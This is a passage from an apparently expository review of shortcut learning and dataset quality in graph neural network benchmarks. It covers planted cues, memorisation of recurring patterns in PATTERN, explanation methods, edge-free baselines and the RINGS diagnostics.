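A planted shortcut can also be a node feature. Younesian and colleagues made 1,000 random graphs of 50 nodes each, gave every node one of five colours at random, and attached one of two tree-shaped motifs to each graph to determine its label. They then added a purple node to every training graph with the first label and a cyan node to every training graph with the second. The test graphs contain neither colour. Their other dataset is the digit graphs described earlier, whose corner colours are random in the test data.

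The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Random graphs (guessing gives 50) | Digit graphs (guessing gives 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 26.3 ± 12.6 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 0.20 ± 0.12 as printed |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 31.5 ± 6.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 22.6 ± 3.9 |

GIN's score of 0.20 on the digit graphs is probably a fraction, meaning 20 per cent. A network that used only randomised colours would still be right about one time in ten. To score 0.2 per cent, it would have to be wrong almost every time, which could happen only if the test colours never matched the digit. Younesian and colleagues describe GIN's result as a sharp drop, but if the figure is a fraction, GIN did only slightly worse than GAT.

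On the random graphs, GIN and GAT performed close to chance, and the other two networks varied so much between runs that they may not have done much better. The motif was learnable in at least some runs. When Younesian and colleagues added a training penalty for relying on nodes outside the motif, average accuracy rose to between 71 and 74 per cent, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. They did not report how the same networks perform when trained on graphs without any cue, which would have been the natural comparison.

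The cue colours, purple and cyan, also have a feature value of 100, while ordinary colours have a value of 1. One cue node therefore adds about twice as much to the sum of a graph's features as all 50 nodes of the original random graph. The cue also dominates training. In a linear model, a step of plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and that change is multiplied by the input again when the model computes its output, so a cue of 100 moves the prediction 10,000 times as far per step as a cue of 1. Practical optimisers rescale their steps, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

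Younesian and colleagues also trained without early stopping, which normally ends training once accuracy on validation data stops improving. They left it out because it can hide the effect of a shortcut. That makes sense for testing a method of removing shortcuts, but it means the results come from conditions that strongly favour learning the shortcut.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) varied the strength of a cue in node classification to create groups of networks that relied on different signals. It used these groups to evaluate measures of how similar two networks' internal vectors are. The researchers appended a code for a label to every node's features. A set share of the training nodes (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent) received the code for their true label, and the rest received a random one. All test nodes received random codes.

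These percentages slightly understate how often the code is correct. On Cora, which has seven classes, a random code is correct one time in seven, so a share of 50 per cent makes the code correct for about 57 per cent of nodes.

Test accuracy generally fell substantially as the share rose. The effect was smallest on Cora, probably because the networks could easily fit its training labels without the shortcut. How much a network relies on a shortcut therefore depends partly on how hard the intended signal is to learn, and testing with a planted shortcut on an easy task may make an architecture look more robust than it is.

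GraphSAGE appeared to be the most sensitive network, and Klabunde and colleagues suggest this may be due to how it updates nodes. A plausible mechanism is that GraphSAGE passes a test node's misleading code to the next layer unmixed, whereas a GCN mixes it with the neighbours' codes, which are also random at test time and partly cancel out.

Klabunde and colleagues used only shares of 0, 50 and 100 per cent in their benchmark because the five groups of networks were not clearly separate. Differences of 25 percentage points in the strength of a perfect label code were evidently hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

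Natural shortcuts are usually weaker and messier than these cues. For example, molecular weight was only a rough guide to skin allergies in the data discussed earlier. Weight also depends on the atoms that make up the reactive groups, so randomising one would change the other. A GNN that learns a cue with a value of 100 might not learn a correlation of this kind. A network could also not rely on a single conspicuous cue but still combine many faint ones.

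A planted test therefore shows that a network can take a shortcut under the experiment's conditions, but does not estimate how often networks do so on real data. Karn and Jensen's cliques and stars have the same limitation. An experimenter can make the test more realistic by planting the cue in real graphs, keeping its values on the same scale as the other features, and including strengths close to the correlations already in the data.

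### A benchmark with a hundred recurring patterns

PATTERN, a popular benchmark for node classification, contains an unintended shortcut. Each of its graphs consists of a host graph and a smaller random graph, called the pattern, and the task is to identify the pattern's nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, found at least 37 papers from 2024 to 2026 that report results on it. Researchers have treated such scores as evidence of what an architecture can capture.

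The host has five blocks of 5 to 34 nodes each. Two nodes have a 50 per cent chance of an edge if they are in the same block and a 35 per cent chance if they are in different blocks. The pattern also has 5 to 34 nodes, each with a 50 per cent chance of an edge to any other node in the pattern or the host. Every node has one of three feature values, chosen at random.

The software that generated the benchmark drew only 100 patterns. It planted each one, with the same edges and features, in 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test graphs, and drew only the hosts and connecting edges afresh for each graph. A model can therefore find a pattern in the test data either by detecting a group of nodes with unusually many edges or by recognising a pattern it saw in training.

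To show how well recognition alone can perform, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote a lookup program that copies the 100 patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for them. It scored 96.6 per cent, compared with 89.8 for the best published network. The score is the average of the accuracy on pattern nodes and on host nodes, so labelling every node "host" gives 50. The program works because large patterns almost never occur by chance. An average host contains about seven chance copies of a given 10-node pattern, but only about 0.00000002 of a given 14-node pattern. On graphs with new patterns, the program scored 50.6.

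Detection can also achieve high accuracy. In a graph of average size, the probabilities above give a pattern node about 58 edges and a host node about 46, with a standard deviation of about five. A cut-off halfway between them would classify roughly 86 per cent of each group correctly. Logistic regression on a node's degree and the size of the graph scored 85.2 per cent, and 86.6 per cent with added statistics about nodes up to two steps away. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also built a "pattern-blind" predictor that knows the edge probabilities but none of the patterns. It scored 86.8 per cent, so a network that scores much higher has probably memorised something.

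They tested this on five published architectures. GatedGCN-PE is a message-passing network, GRIT and PPGT are transformers, CKGConv is a kind of graph convolution, and GRASS combines message passing with attention and extra edges. They trained each three or four times on the original data, then generated new test graphs with familiar or new patterns. The last column of the table compares familiar patterns with new ones of the same sizes. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

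| Method | Official test | New graphs, familiar patterns | New graphs, new patterns | Loss when sizes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 3.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 8.1 |
| Pattern-blind predictor | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
| Two-step logistic regression | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
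| Lookup program | 96.6 | 96.9 | 50.6 | – |

The newly generated graphs with familiar patterns serve as a control. Every network scored about as well on them as on the official test, so the new hosts do not explain the results with new patterns. With new patterns, GRASS and PPGT fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and the logistic regression beat every training run of all five networks.

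GRASS and PPGT fell to about four points below the pattern-blind methods, which score about 86 per cent. Losing the benefit of memory would only have brought them down to that level. Memorising the patterns seems to have hindered the networks from learning to detect new ones, or else the absence of the memorised patterns misled them.

Three experiments with CKGConv give stronger evidence that the loss is tied to the patterns. In the first, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed 20 of the 100 patterns from the training and validation data. On official test graphs with those patterns, the network scored 3.3 to 5.1 points lower than one trained on all 100. This result doesn't depend on newly generated graphs.

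Next, they gave every training and validation graph a new pattern. CKGConv's score on unseen patterns rose by about two points, to the level of the pattern-blind predictor, and its advantage on the official test disappeared. The architecture can evidently learn to detect patterns when memorising them doesn't help.

Finally, they drew three new libraries of 100 patterns and reused each one as PATTERN does. The networks scored 1.6 to 2.1 points above the pattern-blind predictor on patterns from their own library and 1.5 to 2.4 points below it on other patterns. Reusing patterns is therefore enough to create the dependence, whatever the patterns are.

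The validation data probably made the problem worse. Researchers normally keep the version of a network that does best on the validation graphs, and in PATTERN those graphs contain the same 100 patterns, so this method favors versions that have memorized them. It also led to much longer training when patterns recurred. However, the longer training does not explain the whole difference, because networks trained on recurring patterns were already 0.4 to 1.2 points worse on unfamiliar ones after the same amount of training.

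These retraining experiments covered only CKGConv, so the evidence on what causes the loss is weaker for GRASS and PPGT. Their losses are large, however, and appeared in every run. The GRASS and PPGT networks also scored about a point higher on the official test than the published versions, so the published versions might lose somewhat less. But the PPGT run closest to the published score still lost 6.4 points.

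Relying on memory is a shortcut only if the score is meant to measure whether a network can find patterns it has never seen. The benchmark's creators described the task as finding a fixed pattern in larger graphs, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi agree that the official test is fair for that purpose.

Ordinary perturbation tests would probably have missed the problem. Randomising the edges destroys both the dense group of nodes and the memorised pattern, so a fall in accuracy would not show which one a network had used. Feature tests can mislead too. Each pattern in PATTERN has fixed features that help to identify it, but Liu and colleagues, in the taxonomy discussed earlier, list the dataset's features as irrelevant to its task.

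### Whether explanations find the shortcut

Explanation methods estimate how much each feature, node or edge contributed to a prediction. If they worked reliably, they could reveal a shortcut without special test data. Planted shortcuts are a good way to test their reliability.

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, report a favourable result for node classification. They added a feature that was present in 95 per cent of the nodes of one class and 5 per cent of all other nodes, and trained GCNs and GATs on the altered data. Their method, GRAFT, picks ten varied nodes from each class and applies integrated gradients to them:

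$$\text{IG}_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the node's feature vector and $f_c$ is the network's score for class *c*. The formula scales the features from zero to their actual values and sums how much feature *i* changes the score along the way. GRAFT averages the absolute values over the ten nodes and ranks the features by that average. The added feature ranked first for its class in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, second in one and third in the other. Each combination had a single training run.

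The experiment was meant to separate features that the network uses from features that are merely common in a class, but it doesn't quite do so. Few words appear in 95 per cent of the documents on a topic, so counting the most common features, without using the network, would very likely also have ranked the added feature at or near the top. A harder test would include an equally common feature that the network ignores. Randomising each feature in the test data would show which ones it ignores.

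Another limitation is that the formula multiplies by $x_i$, so a feature with the value zero always gets zero importance. If a network assigns a node to some other class *because* the added feature is missing, GRAFT can't show that for that node. And since GRAFT ranks only node features, it would not reveal reliance on a graph's size or on a ladder in Spurious-Motif.

Some GNNs have explanations built in, such as attention weights or a pooling step that keeps only part of the graph. Wu and colleagues tested four of these on Spurious-Motif by measuring what share of the five highest-ranked parts of each graph belonged to the motif. For the attention-based network, the share was 18.3 per cent without bias, 18.2 per cent at *b* = 0.7 and 13.4 per cent at *b* = 0.9. At *b* = 0.7, the shortcut had already lowered its test accuracy from 43.1 to 37.4 per cent, although the share had hardly changed.

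The lower share at *b* = 0.9 is ambiguous. If the network had switched to the base, a faithful explanation *should* point to the base, so a low score for finding the motif would suggest that the explanation works. Resolving this requires a network whose reliance on the shortcut is established separately. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) takes a step toward this using MixMotif, which is similar to Spurious-Motif. It deliberately trains a biased GNN and tests whether explanation methods expose the bias.

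Younesian and colleagues also use explanations to find shortcuts, and they acknowledge that correcting an explanation may not help if it fails to capture the network's reasoning. Even when an explanation is faithful, a reader has to recognise the shortcut in it. Sahoo and Mishra suggest flagging important features that have no clear connection to the class. They knew which feature they had added, but someone auditing a rumour detector might see Paul Walker's name ranked as the most important feature and find that reasonable for a story about his death.

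PATTERN would be harder still, because the memorised pattern and the dense group of nodes that a network is supposed to detect consist of the same nodes. An explanation that highlighted all of them would look perfect both for a network that had learned to detect patterns and for the lookup program.

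## What these tests found on standard benchmarks

Researchers used PATTERN for years before anyone showed that networks could solve it from memory. They began to doubt the standard graph-classification datasets earlier, because models that ignored the edges did so well on them.

### Baselines that kept up

Luzhnica, Day and Lio (2019), in *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines*, pooled the node features of each graph into one vector, which did not include even the number of nodes, and gave it to a three-layer MLP. On DD, a collection of proteins labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes, the MLP reached 80.2 per cent accuracy. The best network in their comparison, a version of DiffPool, reached 81.2 per cent. They also put a single GCN layer in front of the MLP and left that layer's weights at their random starting values. Training the layer changed accuracy by about a percentage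 point or less on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of Reddit discussions, training it raised accuracy from 36.2 to 45.0 per cent.

Later that year, Errica and colleagues compared five GNNs more carefully, using nine datasets and over 47,000 training runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four chemical datasets.

| Dataset | What the label records | Baseline without edges | Best of five GNNs |
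|---|---|---|---|
| DD | enzyme or not | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 76.6 ± 4.3 |
| Proteins | enzyme or not | 75.8 ± 3.7 | 73.7 ± 3.5 |
| Enzymes | which of six enzyme classes | 65.2 ± 6.4 | 59.6 ± 4.5 |
| NCI1 | whether a molecule inhibits lung-cancer cells | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 80.0 ± 1.4 |

No GNN beat the baseline on the first three datasets. The baseline's leads are smaller than the variation between folds, so they don't show that edges do harm there. On NCI1 the GNNs clearly won. Errica and colleagues add that a baseline with 10,000 hidden units could fit only about 67 per cent of the NCI1 training data, while a GIN could fit nearly all of it. The atom counts can't be what limits the baseline to 67 per cent, though, since their tuned baseline scored higher than that on test data.

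The edges of NCI1 are informative even without the atom types. In *Strengthening structural baselines for graph classification using Local Topological Profile*, Adamczyk and Czech (2023) described each graph by its node degrees, some statistics of the neighbours' degrees and three measures of how each edge fits into the graph. They trained a random forest on histograms of these numbers, without atom types. On the same test splits, the forest scored 77.0 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for atom counts alone and 80 per cent for a GIN that used both atom types and structure.

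Li and colleagues investigated why simple models do well elsewhere. Across nine datasets, the numbers of nodes and edges each usually had a correlation with the label above 0.2, and often above 0.4. If a property is normally distributed with the same spread in two equally large classes, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to classify 58 per cent of graphs correctly, and 0.4 is enough for 67 per cent.

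They also generated artificial datasets of 4,096 graphs in which they could set such correlations. When the average degree predicted the label, a GIN and an MLP given only the average degree improved together, so the gap between them stayed small. When only the clustering coefficient predicted it, the GIN improved and the MLP did no better than guessing. On some datasets, then, a GNN can learn a structural property and still score close to a crude baseline.

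To rank real datasets, Li and colleagues turned the gap between two models into a score, which they call effectiveness:

$$\mathcal E=\frac{|\delta|}{R^*(C-1)}\cdot\frac{1-R^*}{1-1/C}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two accuracies, $R^*$ is the lower of the two, and $C$ is the number of classes. The measure adds one such term for structure to one for features. The structural term compares the accuracy achieved using average degree with that of a GNN or a similar method. With a GIN and the accuracies given in the first section, this term is 0.44 for REDDIT-B but only 0.001 for IMDB-B, where the GIN barely beat the average degree.

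The formula gives lower scores to datasets with many classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, a GIN reached 78.5 per cent, 54 points above the feature baseline's 24.1. MNIST's feature term is still only 0.21, half of REDDIT-B's structural term, because the dataset has ten classes. The scores are therefore easier to compare between datasets with the same number of classes.

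A dataset's effectiveness also depends on the metric. On HIV, a large collection of molecules tested against the virus, the MLPs, GINs and GCNs all had accuracies between 96 and 97 per cent, because nearly all the molecules are inactive. When Li and colleagues switched to AUROC, the dataset's effectiveness rose from almost zero to 0.4. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

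### Thirteen perturbations and a profile

A baseline gives one comparison per dataset. Liu and colleagues wanted a fuller description, so they retrained a GNN on 13 perturbed versions of each of 49 datasets. Seven perturbations change the edges and six change the features. Three of those six split the features into a part that varies smoothly along the edges, a part that varies sharply and a part in between, and keep only one of them. For each perturbation *p*, the sensitivity is

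$$s_p=\log_2\frac{\text{AUROC after }p}{\text{AUROC on the original data}}$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a value of −0.58, and the reverse gives +0.58. The 13 values form the dataset's sensitivity profile, and a clustering algorithm then groups datasets with similar profiles.

Twenty-four of the datasets test a model on new graphs, and 21 of these involve graph classification. They formed three clusters:

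- In the first, changing the features did most of the damage. It includes Enzymes and two sets of images converted to graphs.
- In the second, the original features made the edges unnecessary, but structure could partly replace them if they were lost. DD and the HIV molecules belong here.
- In the third, models depended heavily on the edges. It includes NCI1, COLLAB, IMDB-B and the two Reddit datasets.

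Subject matter did not determine a dataset's cluster, since NCI1 and HIV fell into different clusters although both consist of drug-like molecules. The other 25 datasets involve classifying nodes within a single graph, and their edges mattered surprisingly little. Removing structure lowered AUROC most on Flickr, a set of images, where 92 per cent of the original AUROC still remained.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with six GNNs, and the profiles from every pair of GNNs correlated above 0.9, which is good evidence that the clusters do not depend on one update rule. But all six GNNs pass messages between neighbours, so a property that such networks cannot detect would be missing from every profile. Liu and colleagues say the method is fundamentally limited to properties that they can perturb and that the GNN can capture.

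The ratio also makes hard tasks look insensitive. A model that starts at 0.95 and falls to chance has a sensitivity of −0.93, while one that starts at 0.6 and falls to chance has a sensitivity of only −0.26. A nearly flat profile may therefore mean that the perturbations destroyed nothing important, or that the model had learned little.

### RINGS and its pass mark

In RINGS, short for Relevant Information in Node features and Graph Structure, Coupette and colleagues consider a graph dataset good only if its edges and its features both help with the task and supply different information. A *mode perturbation* replaces either the edges or the features and leaves the other unchanged. Their main experiment compares the original data with five perturbed versions: no edges, all possible edges, random edges, random features, and a unique identifier for each node in place of its features.

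For each version they tuned a GCN, a GAT and a GIN, chose the best of the three, and retrained it 100 times with different random seeds and data splits. This gives a distribution of scores for each version. To compare two versions, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D=\max_s\left|F_1(s)-F_2(s)\right|$$

where $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of runs that score *s* or less. If 10 of 100 runs on the original data score 70 per cent or less, and 60 of 100 do so on random edges, *D* is at least 0.5. A permutation test then pools the 200 scores, divides them at random into two groups of 100 and recomputes *D*, 10,000 times over. If random division rarely produces a value as large as the real one, the two versions are *separable*. The threshold is 1 per cent, made stricter to allow for the number of comparisons within each dataset.

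Edges count as informative if networks perform separably better on the original data than on every version with altered edges. The same rule applies to features. When accuracy and AUROC disagree, the verdict is mixed. Only three of the 13 datasets passed on both edges and features: COLLAB, NCI1 and MolHIV, the same HIV molecules as above. Five passed on neither: AIDS, DD, Proteins, REDDIT-B and REDDIT-M. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the datasets, using the best network for each version.

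| Dataset | Original | No edges | All edges | Random edges | Node identifiers | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 82.7 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| NCI1 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 67.0 | 54.8 |
| DD | 69.1 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.1 | 60.6 |
| Enzymes | 57.2 | 61.5 | 56.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 18.2 |
| Proteins | 60.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 61.0 |
| REDDIT-B | 78.1 | 56.4 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 58.0 |

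Classifiers performed best on Enzymes with no edges and on DD with random edges. The Enzymes result is credible because the baseline without edges also performed best in the earlier comparison, and Liu and colleagues found the dataset insensitive to changes in its edges. Networks that overfit to the graph structure would produce this pattern.

On DD, random edges raised accuracy by almost eight points, even though they contain no information about how a protein folds. Size may be the reason. According to Liu and colleagues, graphs in one class of DD have 342 nodes on average and those in the other have 184. In the real graphs, a node has about five neighbours whatever the size of the protein. If Coupette and colleagues used the same edge probability for every graph, nodes in larger random graphs would have more neighbours, which would make size easier for a GNN to detect. Repeating the test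 on proteins of equal size would show whether size is the reason.

Separability measures how consistently two versions differ, not by how much. Peptides, a set of short protein chains, narrowly missed a clean pass because networks had a higher AUROC when every pair of nodes was joined (0.596) than with the real bonds (0.591). With 100 runs each, this gap is enough to make the two versions separable, but it is weak evidence that the real bonds are useless. All the runs also use the same collection of graphs, so the test doesn't measure how the result would change with a new sample.

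### Weak networks in the comparison

A bigger worry is that some of the networks performed poorly. A GNN without edges is much like a structure-agnostic baseline, so their accuracy should be similar. On NCI1, the GNN without edges scored 56.3 per cent in RINGS, while the baseline of Errica and colleagues scored 69.8 per cent. On DD, the scores were 67.8 and 78.4 per cent, respectively.

Part of the reason may be that Coupette and colleagues chose their settings by AUROC, which measures only how well a network ranks the graphs. A network can rank them well and still put the cut-off between classes in the wrong place. On Proteins, the original data gave an AUROC of 0.78 but an accuracy of 60 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for calling every protein an enzyme.

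Weak networks can bias the results in either direction. If a network fails to learn from the intact edges, replacing them doesn't hurt its performance, so the edges appear uninformative. If it fails to learn from the features once the edges are gone, the edges appear more important than they are. NCI1 would pass anyway, because the comparison with a tuned baseline leads to the same conclusion. Independent evidence also counts against DD and Proteins as tests of structure, but the exact ranking of their perturbed versions may not mean much.

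Papers also disagree about what DD contains. Coupette and colleagues describe it as having no node features, whereas Errica and colleagues list 89 node types and Liu and colleagues list 89 features. Conclusions about its features depend on which version of the dataset the networks were given.

### Comparing distances instead of scores

The second half of RINGS needs neither labels nor training. It measures the distance between every two nodes in a graph twice, once from the edges and once from the features, and scales both sets of distances so that the largest is 1. *Mode complementarity* is the average disagreement between them:

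$$\gamma(G,X)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|D_S(i,j)-D_F(i,j)\right|$$

$D_S$ holds the distances computed from the edges and $D_F$ those computed from the features. Coupette and colleagues use a structural distance based on how quantities spread through the graph, but this example uses the number of steps between two nodes, which is easier to work out by hand. In the five-node graph from the first section, nodes 1 and 5 are three steps apart, the largest distance in the graph, so their scaled distance is 1. Their features are 1 and 0, and the largest difference between any two features is 3, so their scaled feature distance is 1/3. The pair contributes the difference between these two distances, 2/3. Nodes 3 and 5 are two steps apart and their features differ by 2, so both scaled distances are 2/3 and the pair contributes 0. The average over all ten pairs is 0.27.

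A related measure, *mode diversity*, is computed from one set of distances at a time as $1-|1-2\bar D|$, where $\bar D$ is the average scaled distance. It is zero when all nodes are equally far apart, since such distances don't show how the nodes differ. IMDB-M, which links actors who have worked together, has a structural diversity of only 0.09. Each of its graphs consists of one actor and that actor's colleagues, so no two people are more than two steps apart.

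Based on both halves of RINGS, Coupette and colleagues recommend keeping MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides, and retiring Enzymes, Proteins, COLLAB, IMDB-B and IMDB-M. They would retire COLLAB even though it gets the highest grade for separability. They think the other five datasets have enough variety to be useful with better tasks or better data modelling.

Across datasets and perturbations, higher complementarity generally went with higher AUROC. But distances based on features can differ from distances based on edges without both being informative, as they would if the features were random numbers. The Reddit datasets are a milder example. They score well on both kinds of diversity, although their node features are degrees, which can be computed from the edges and so add no new information.

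### Do Reddit threads depend on structure?

Liu and colleagues classify the Reddit datasets as dependent on structure, while Coupette and colleagues call the structure of these datasets uninformative. In REDDIT-B, each graph represents a discussion, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The task is to distinguish question-and-answer threads from other discussions.

Liu and colleagues rewire half the edges and preserve every node's degree, whereas Coupette and colleagues draw entirely new edges. This difference cannot be the main reason their results differ. Drawing new edges is the harsher change and should have made structure look more important, but Coupette and colleagues found no loss in performance.

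The features matter more. REDDIT-B has no node features of its own. Liu and colleagues used networks with mean pooling. If every node starts with the same constant, such a network produces the same output for every graph once the edges are removed, so its AUROC must fall to 0.5. The networks in RINGS had node degrees as features, which stayed in $X$ when the edges changed. The effect is fairly clear on IMDB-B, where RINGS networks scored 71.6 per cent without edges, although a model given only the number of nodes does no better than guessing.

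Deleting the edges seriously hurt performance in both studies. RINGS still calls the edges uninformative because random edges, combined with the original degrees, worked slightly better than the real ones. "Uninformative" in RINGS therefore means that some replacement for the edges works as well, which is a much weaker claim than saying that structure does not predict the label.

Other studies show how much each level of structural detail contributes. In the table below, the average-degree row comes from Li and colleagues, the last row from Adamczyk and Czech, and the rest from Errica and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

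| Information given to the model | IMDB-B | REDDIT-B | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 50.7 | 72.1 | 55.0 |
| Average degree | 70.6 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Degree of every node, no edges | 70.8 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| All edges, constant features (GIN) | 66.8 | 87.0 | 75.9 |
| All edges and node degrees (GIN) | 71.2 | 89.9 | 75.6 |
| Statistics of degrees and edges (random forest) | 74.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

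Size alone classifies 72 per cent of REDDIT-B threads correctly, because threads in one class average 641 users and those in the other 218. The average degree is nearly the same in both classes, about 2.3 and 2.4, so it is a poor baseline that exaggerates what a GNN adds. Using each node's degree brings accuracy to 82 per cent, and the arrangement of the edges adds another eight or nine points.

This evidence supports Liu and colleagues' claim that the label depends on structure, though much of that structure is very simple. The RINGS conclusion about REDDIT-B looks unreliable even by its own definition. Its best network scored 78.1 per cent on the original data, below the 82.2 per cent possible from node degrees alone. Without edges, the networks still had those degrees but reached only 56.4 per cent. Because these networks left so much of the signal unused, their results can't show whether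 the remaining edges matter.

### COLLAB and the meaning of "structure"

RINGS finds COLLAB's structure informative, yet in experiments by Li and colleagues, predicting from the average degree scored 67.7 per cent, almost matching a GIN's 69.9 per cent.

That near-tie depends partly on a weak GIN. The GINs that Errica and colleagues trained scored about 76 per cent, the random forest 79.4, and the best RINGS network 82.7. Average degree scored far below all of these. On IMDB-B, though, the tie remains, since no GIN in the table beats average degree by even one point.

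The rest of the conflict comes from two uses of the word "structure". Average degree is a structural property, so a good score for it shows that structure predicts a physicist's field. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a GNN could find anything beyond average degree. RINGS also leaves the degrees in the features, so its edge perturbations test whether the arrangement of the edges adds anything to them. The real edges scored only three points higher than random ones, but scores varied so little between runs that the difference was clearly separable.

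COLLAB's passing result on the feature test has the same problem. Replacing its features lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, but those features were node degrees, which are computed from the edges. The dataset therefore passed a test meant to find two different sources of information when it had only the edges.

### Diagnostics without a graph network

Some newer tests avoid the problem of weak GNNs by not training any. Von Moos and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the RINGS group, summarise each graph as a list of structural measurements and give it to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They compare this with two versions of the node features. The first sums the features over all nodes. The second also sums them over neighbours several times, as a GIN does, but without learned weights. If the second version beats the first, the arrangement of features along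 the edges is probably useful. If the structural measurements improve the result further, the task involves structure that simple message passing misses.

On 26 datasets, these simple models were often competitive with GNNs and transformers, and sometimes better. The measurements can also detect differences that ordinary GNNs cannot. Four of them distinguished 292 of 400 pairs of graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot tell apart, while the best GNN in the comparison distinguished 281. A high score for the measurements therefore shows that structural information is available, but not that an ordinary GNN can use it.

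*Graph Label Alignment* (Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset two scores. *Structural label alignment* is the accuracy of simple classifiers given 48 measurements of a graph's structure, including its size. *Feature label alignment* is their accuracy when given only the average feature vector. Datasets without their own features get no feature score, which avoids the confusion over COLLAB. GNNs and a graph transformer tended to do well on datasets where either score was high and badly where both were low.

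Akula and colleagues rank the datasets by the average of the two scores, which can hide why a task is easy. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.7 and 0.7, but in the first case a model could reach 90 per cent from one source alone, so the pair of scores is more useful than the average. Akula and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are also hard to interpret, because the labels may be noisy or the classifiers may have missed something.

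*GraphBench* (2025), a new suite of benchmarks, supplies standard data splits and tuning procedures. For some datasets, it also tests models on graphs that differ systematically from the training data. These tests could expose a model that relies on graph size if the relation between size and label changes in the test data, but they would not reveal a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data.

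Akula and colleagues built tasks that no model can solve from structure or features alone. In their Twins datasets, each random graph appears several times with the same edges and the same number of nodes of each of three types. In one class, the types are placed at random. In the others, they depend on the nodes' roles, so that, for instance, the most central nodes share one type. The number of nodes, their degrees and the average features therefore don't help a model predict the label, which depends only on how types are matched to positions.

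The GNNs and the transformer stayed close to guessing. Akula and colleagues suggest that standard networks lose the match between features and positions when they pool the nodes into one vector. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, at least when the roles depend on centrality. Suppose a graph has 60 nodes, and the least, middle and most connected thirds have 8, 10 and 12 neighbours each. If the 20 nodes of one type fill the most connected third, their neighbour counts add up to 240. If they are placed at random, the total would be about 200, with a standard deviation of 6. Summing over neighbours once and then sum pooling would show the difference. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, three of the networks in the study, mostly average over neighbours, so a network that sums would be a fairer test of whether pooling causes the failure.
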